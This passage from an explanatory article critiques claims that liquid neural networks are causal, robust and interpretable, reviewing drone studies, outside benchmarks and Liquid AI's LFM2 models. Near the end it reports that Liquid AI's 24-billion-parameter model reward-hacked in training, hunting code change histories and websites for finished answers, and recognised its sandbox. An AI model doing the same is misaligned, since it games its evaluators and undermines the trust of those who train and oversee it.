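Here x is the activity of the regions and I is the input, such as a picture shown to the patient. The coefficient a describes how the regions affect each other without input, b describes how the input changes those effects, and c describes how the input drives the regions directly.

Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), took up the resemblance and tried to prove that LTC networks are causal. The simplest case is a single neuron whose f depends only on the input. For small inputs, f is roughly f₀ + k·I, where f₀ is its value without input and k is its slope. Substituting this into the LTC equation gives

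a = −(1/τ + f₀), b = −k, c = k·A

plus a constant. Vorbach and colleagues derived b and c for a whole network, calling them the coefficients of "internal" and "external" interventions. They also cited an earlier proof that the LTC equation has only one solution from any starting point, so the present state and the input determine what comes next. From these two properties they concluded that an LTC network is a dynamic causal model. This appears to be the proof that Rus mentioned to AI2050.

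The proof concerns the network's own equation, not the world. The "interventions" are effects of the input on the neurons. An LTC network with random weights satisfies the conditions, and so does one that has learned to steer by an accidental feature of its training data. Vorbach and colleagues added that training helps such a network learn "the causal mapping" of a task, but mathematically they derive only how to calculate the gradients for training.

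The conditions may not single out liquid networks. Vorbach and colleagues ruled out a basic kind of continuous-time network because its equation has no term for the input. But the CT-RNN, as Hasani and colleagues write it, has a function that takes in the state and the input together, so b and c are generally not zero. With a smooth function such as tanh, its solution is also unique. By this standard, an ordinary CT-RNN seems to be causal too. Vorbach and colleagues also stated that LSTMs "are not causal models", but did not prove it. They conceded that they had no direct theoretical way to settle the question for such networks. They relied instead on their flight experiments and attention maps, which they took to suggest that an LSTM's gates do not help causality.

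### Causes and attention maps

The other argument that liquid networks are causal is based on attention maps. In the announcement of the 2020 driving experiment, Hasani praised the NCP for concentrating on the curbside and the horizon. A year later, in his MIT lecture with Rus, he showed a CNN whose attention map was brightest at the sides of the road. He objected that "the causal structure here is missing", because a driver looks at the road ahead.

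These judgements are hard to reconcile. The edge of the road determines where the car may go, so it is a good thing to steer by, and it can't be a proper cause for one network and a distraction for another. The maps also change with the season. Farsang and colleagues found that their networks, including the sparse liquid one, responded mainly to the road itself in summer and to its edges in winter. Snow presumably makes the edges more useful, but it doesn't change the causes of good steering.

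The maps describe only the front end, so researchers would need another experiment to learn what the controller does with the highlighted pixels. They could erase or move the curb in the image and see whether the steering changes accordingly. The drone studies come closer to this, because they changed the scenery and sometimes the target.

### Flights in a simulator

Vorbach and colleagues trained networks to fly a simulated drone by imitating an automatic path planner. In the first task the drone flew to a red cube less than 25 metres away. In the second it chased a moving target, and in the third, "hiking", it followed a series of markers. The CT-GRU is a continuous-time version of the GRU. All the networks had similar numbers of parameters and trained only on clear weather. Each made 50 attempts per condition:

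| Task and condition | NCP | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CT-GRU | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, clear | 48% | 24% | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Fixed target, fog | 40% | 22% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Fixed target, light rain | 52% | 22% | 18% | 60% | 32% |
| Fixed target, heavy rain | 60% | 4% | 2% | 32% | 2% |
| Fixed target, partly hidden | 32% | 20% | 24% | 28% | 4% |
| Chase, clear | 78% | 66% | 52% | 38% | 50% |
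| Chase, fog | 52% | 62% | 42% | 36% | 42% |
| Chase, light rain | 84% | 56% | 62% | 48% | 54% |
| Chase, heavy rain | 54% | 44% | 44% | 42% | 28% |
| Hiking, clear | 30% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The NCP came first in eight of the ten conditions, with large leads in hiking and in heavy rain with a fixed target. Some of the other differences are small. With 50 attempts each, the gap between 48% and 40% could easily be due to chance. Oddly, the NCP also reached the fixed target more often in heavy rain than in clear weather. Vorbach and colleagues wrote that heavy rain made every model worse, and they did not explain this result.

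As in the 2020 experiment, passive tests were a poor guide to how well a network performed when it was in control. The ODE-RNN imitated the hiking demonstrations in the forest more closely than any other network, but it completed only 4% of its hikes.

Vorbach and colleagues said the NCP's attention maps highlighted the red cube while the other networks' maps did not, and took this as support for their theory. Yet the NCP missed the cube in more than half of its clear-weather flights, so finding the right object in the image evidently isn't enough to fly to it.

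### Flights from the woods to the city

The second study, which used a real drone, is the source of Rus's story about a drone that learned in the woods and then flew in the city. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) recorded a human pilot flying towards objects in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. To train all the networks, they varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the images and added artificial approach flights, made by zooming in on still pictures. The artificial flights increased the training data more than 2.5 times.

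In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair centred in the picture for 10 seconds. Each network flew 40 times in each of four places: the training wood, another part of the wood, a lawn on the MIT campus, and a brick patio with decoy chairs, some of them red. The GRU-ODE is another continuous-time relative of the GRU, and the TCN (temporal convolutional network) applies filters to a sequence of past frames.

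| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CfC network's results are impressive. On the patio it reached the right chair in 27 of 40 flights, against 11 for the LSTM, a difference too large to put down to luck in the flights. It also did best in most of the other tests. From 20 metres, twice the training distance, it succeeded in 9 flights out of 10, the NCP in 5 and the LSTM in none. On a course of three chairs with decoys and glare, it completed 70% of its 20 runs, against 30% for the LSTM. However, when the researchers hid half the chair behind a black curtain, the CfC network lost about 30% of its success rate, while the NCP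 and the ODE-RNN kept theirs.

Chahine and colleagues concluded that this level of robustness was "exclusive to liquid networks", in both the LTC and the CfC form. The lawn results don't support this, because the LSTM reached the chair 25 times there and the NCP 23. Both liquid networks also had sparse wiring, and the study didn't test an ordinary network with sparse wiring. Given the results of Farsang and colleagues, the wiring is an obvious alternative explanation.

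The range is also modest. MIT EECS's announcement, *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, mentions search and rescue as a possible use, but the best network found the chair in 2 out of 10 flights from 30 metres.

### Causal understanding or robustness?

In the 2021 lecture, Hasani argued that a system which captures the causal structure of its data can cope with conditions outside its training. Even if he is right, coping with new conditions does not show that a system has captured causal structure. A network that has learned to recognise a particular chair, and to fly towards it, will work in a wood and on a patio without any model of cause and effect. The networks in these studies produce velocity commands and do not predict what the camera would see if a gust pushed the drone to the left, so the flights cannot test whether the networks are causal in the usual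 sense.

The flights are relevant in a weaker sense. Chahine and colleagues wrote that they were mainly interested in whether a network understands its task, rather than in "causality in the abstract". The pilot flew forward because of the chair, not the trees, and a good imitator should do the same. Changing the trees, adding decoys and turning the chair around all test this, and the CfC network passed more often than the others. It is reasonable to say that the CfC network relied mostly on the chair.

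But the theory does not explain which networks passed. Vorbach and colleagues proved their result for the LTC equation, which the NCP uses, but not for the CfC formula. Yet the CfC network did better than the NCP away from the woods. On the lawn, so did the LSTM, which Vorbach and colleagues class as not causal.

The flights also show that a convincing attention map does not guarantee the right behaviour. Chahine and colleagues describe cases in which the LSTM's front end picked out the chair but the drone still flew away or chose a decoy. They also found that varying the training images greatly improved the maps of all the networks, so a convincing map can come from better training data.

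Other roboticists have nevertheless adopted the causal label. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) counts continuous-time networks among the methods that let robots reason about actions and their outcomes, but notes that researchers tested most such work in simulation. Rus's group has kept working on the transfer to real flight. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2025), Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid networks in a realistic simulator and then flew a real drone with them. They describe their aim as better "generalization and robustness to distribution shifts", which also describes what the 2023 flights measured more accurately than the causal label does.

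## Do the advantages hold in independent tests and in larger models?

Almost all the evidence so far, including the first benchmark scores, comes from the people who developed liquid networks. In the original LTC paper, Hasani and colleagues compared the LTC network with three other continuous-time networks and an LSTM on seven prediction tasks. One of the three was the neural ODE, in which an ordinary neural network sets the rate of change directly, without a built-in pull towards zero. They trained every network five times.

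| Task and measure | LTC | LSTM | Best other continuous-time network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures (accuracy) | 69.55% | 64.57% | 68.31% (CT-GRU) |
| Room occupancy (accuracy) | 94.63% | 93.18% | 94.54% (CT-RNN) |
| Activity recognition (accuracy) | 95.67% | 95.85% | 97.26% (neural ODE) |
| Sequential MNIST, handwritten digits (accuracy) | 97.57% | 98.41% | 98.27% (CT-GRU) |
| Traffic (squared error, lower is better) | 0.099 | 0.169 | 0.224 (CT-RNN) |
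| Power use (squared error, lower is better) | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.586 (CT-GRU) |
| Ozone (F1 score, higher is better) | 0.302 | 0.284 | 0.260 (CT-GRU) |

The LTC network led on four of the seven tasks. On traffic, its error was 41% below the LSTM's, a difference far larger than the variation between training runs. It beat the runner-up by only 0.09 percentage points on occupancy, and its leads on gestures and ozone were only about as large as the variation between runs. It came last of the five models on activity recognition.

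The LTC network also led in predicting the movements of a simulated running robot, with an error of 2.31 against 2.50 for the LSTM. In a second activity test, it scored 88.2% against 84.6% for the best rival. However, Hasani and colleagues took the rivals' scores in that test from an earlier paper instead of training those networks themselves. They also warned that LTC networks need a lot of computing time and memory, have weak long-term memory, and depend heavily on the solver for their performance.

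### Tests by other groups

The outside result that most favours liquid networks is about missing data. In *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) compared CfC networks with LSTMs on four tasks. Thu and Supnithi work at Thailand's National Electronics and Computer Technology Center. For two of the tasks, the team trained the networks on complete data and then deleted parts of the test data at random. With 30% missing, the CfC network recognised 91.8% of digits filmed with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The LSTM recognised 77.5%. On sketches with 30% missing, the LSTM did better, by 74.3% to 68.8%. The CfC network was ahead on sketches only when half or more of the data was missing and both networks were mostly wrong.

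On complete data, the CfC network and the LSTM performed similarly. The CfC network identified 99.4% of digits correctly and the LSTM 99.1%, while on sketches the LSTM scored 97.0% and the CfC network 95.8%. In reading handwriting, the LSTM got 10.9% of characters wrong and the CfC network 12.4%. Thu and colleagues wrote that the CfC network had the lower error rate on this task, which contradicts their figures. The CfC network came close with 6.2 million parameters, compared with the LSTM's 11.1 million, but the LSTM had twice as many units and read each line in both directions.

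Thu and colleagues' medical result needs the most caution. On hospital records, a CfC network raised 2 false alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while an LSTM raised 151. They concluded that the CfC network was the better candidate for clinical use. But it detected 10% of the sepsis cases and the LSTM detected 22%, which their figures imply is about 35 and 80 of roughly 370 cases. The CfC network may have raised fewer false alarms mostly because it raised fewer alarms overall. They ran each test once and acknowledged that the tests need repeating.

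Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China got worse results for liquid networks. Razzaq, Kanjaraway and Zhao (2026), in *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning*, tested LTC and CfC networks among the rivals to a design of their own. That design uses attention, a mechanism that weighs each part of a sequence by its relevance to the part being processed. It also borrows the liquid equation and the NCP's wiring, so the researchers had a reason to want their own network to win, but no obvious reason to favour an LSTM over an LTC network. These are their averages over five training runs:

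| Test | LTC | CfC | CT-RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits as irregular events (accuracy) | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| A person's activity (accuracy) | 88.1% | 88.6% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| CarRacing game (accuracy) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| Udacity driving simulator (squared error) | 0.0245 | 0.0198 | 0.0206 | 0.0181 |
| Bearing wear, training dataset (error score) | 48.1 | 47.8 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
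| Bearing wear, second dataset (error score) | 36.8 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Bearing wear, third dataset (error score) | 61.8 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 44.1 |

On both lane-keeping tasks, the LTC network came last of nine recurrent networks. These were passive tests, which poorly predict how well a network actually drives. Within each task, all the recurrent networks also had the same number of units (64 in CarRacing, for instance), so the comparison does not test whether a small liquid network can replace a larger network of another kind.

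The bearing tests measure robustness more directly because they involve a distribution shift. The networks learned to estimate how long a machine's bearings would last from vibrations in one dataset, then made the same estimates for bearings in two others. The two liquid networks had the highest errors of the nine on both new datasets. Scores varied widely between runs, but these results give no evidence that liquid neurons cope especially well with new conditions.

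Razzaq and colleagues also drew saliency maps for the CarRacing game. They found that only their own design's maps were concentrated on the road's horizon, the feature the 2020 team had praised in the NCP's maps.

A later comparison from the same university shows how much such rankings depend on the set-up. In *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave every network one layer of 64 units and the same learning rate, without tuning any of them. On the irregular digits, the CfC network scored 96.1% and the LSTM 89.2%, the reverse of the earlier order. The CT-RNN, whose time constants are fixed, did better than the LTC network on all four tasks and better than the CfC network on three, although some of these gaps were within the margin of error.

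Razzaq and colleagues also measured running time. A sequence of 1,024 steps took the LSTM 3.0 seconds, the LTC network 12.7 and the CfC network 15.4. This conflicts with the speed-up that the developers reported for CfC. The software may explain the difference, since the team ran every model in one framework and rewrote some models for it. By their count, the CfC network needed less than half as much arithmetic as the LTC network. Even so, an engineer who picks a CfC network for speed has reason to time it on the robot's own computer.

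Liquid networks did better in the 2021 driving study, *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Ahmedov, Yi and Sui (2021), at the University of Aberdeen, placed two NCPs side by side to imitate the brain's two hemispheres, and compared several versions with a CNN. They trained the networks on recordings of real driving in sunshine and tested them on other recordings. The best double NCP had 5.8% less error than the CNN in cloudy weather and 34% less at night. On an unfamiliar simulator track, a different version had 6.6% less error.

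Two things weaken this result. Ahmedov and colleagues could pick the best of several versions after seeing the test scores, and they dropped one version from the road data experiments because it trained slowly and did badly. They also compared their versions only with a network that has no memory, so an LSTM, which has memory, might have done just as well.

The same doubt applies to a diploma thesis from TU Wien, Grosu's university. Stănușoiu (2025), in *Modeling system dynamics In partially-observable environments using biologically-inspired recurrent neural networks*, added LTC and CfC networks to an existing control program for simulated machines. The program then performed better with noisy sensors and solved a difficult balancing task it had previously failed, though any recurrent memory might have helped.

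None of these outside groups had a liquid network drive a real car, so their work does not independently confirm the 2020 road test. The original researchers ran the later test with the Lexus.

### From liquid neurons to Liquid AI's language models

Language models have to handle sequences of thousands of items, which is just where LTC networks are weak. One way round this was to borrow from state-space models, which also describe a changing state x but use a simpler equation:

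dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here u is the input, and A and B are grids of numbers that stay fixed after training, so a computer can process a whole sequence in parallel instead of step by step. S4 is a well-known model of this kind. Hasani and other researchers turned it into Liquid-S4 by adding a term that lets the input alter how the state changes, as it does in an LTC neuron.

According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), Liquid-S4's developers reported better scores than S4's on the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks with sequences of 1,024 to more than 16,000 steps. The survey adds that the liquid term requires extra computation and may make training less stable. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) introduced S5, another successor to S4 that has no liquid term, and reports a higher average for it on the same tasks than for either S4 or Liquid-S4.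 These results come from the models' own developers, so the ranking is uncertain, but a model evidently doesn't need liquid dynamics to do well on long sequences.

Liquid AI, the company Rus co-founded, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when it searched for the best design for language models that run on phones and laptops. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists CfC and Liquid-S4 among the candidate components. The company trained candidate models, scored them on more than 50 internal tests, and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor. The search repeatedly led to a design with neither component. Adding state-space or similar components did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or made them use more memory.

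The winning design consists mostly of gated short convolutions, with a few layers of attention. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a convolution block computes three lists of numbers, B, C and h. It then produces

output = Linear(C × Conv(B × h))

where Conv is a filter that spans three tokens and Linear is a weighted sum. B and C act as gates. They depend on the input, so they can strengthen or suppress parts of the signal, and in that respect they loosely resemble f in the LTC equation. But the block has no differential equation and no time constant, and no state in it decays over time. The version with 1.2 billion parameters has ten such blocks and six attention blocks.

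The company's largest model keeps this design. Liquid AI's announcement of 13 October, *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), describes a model with 24 billion parameters, about 2 billion of which are active for any one token. Most layers have 64 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use four at a time. The LFM2 models are not liquid neural networks in the sense of the LTC and CfC papers, though Razzaq and colleagues' description of the family as "liquid-inspired" is historically fair.

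### What carries over from 19 neurons

The larger models are still meant to run on small devices, which addresses Rus's complaint that today's models are too big for a robot to carry. However, they are not compact in her original sense. The 24-billion-parameter model is small only by the standards of language models, and has about 300,000 times as many parameters as the whole 2020 driving system, including its camera layers.

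The case for interpretability changes even more in larger models. The 2020 team could examine all 19 neurons one by one. Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons in the feed-forward part of each of its 16 layers, or about 131,000 in all, and nobody can inspect that many by eye. Rus's group fitted decision trees to eight command neurons, but using that method on the larger model would require an enormous list of possible meanings to choose from.

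The mathematical results don't apply to the language models, because the stability theorems and the argument that the networks are causal both start from the LTC equation, which those models do not use. The drone flights tested NCP and CfC controllers, so they are not evidence that a language model from the same company will be robust.

Liquid AI also found familiar safety problems while training its 24-billion-parameter model. At one stage, the model engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. It searched for finished answers in the change history of the code it was meant to fix and on public websites. It also identified its setting as a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The company thought similar patterns in the training data might explain this, and it tightened the sandboxes.

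### Can large models be inspected?

Rus's argument for small networks also assumes that nobody can find out how large ones reach their decisions. That may be too sweeping. Liquid AI designed its 24-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before each answer, although written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer.

The sound part of Rus's argument is that studying single neurons gets harder as a model grows. Even if each neuron in a large model had one clear job, thousands of them could affect the same decision, and an engineer would still have to work out how they combine.
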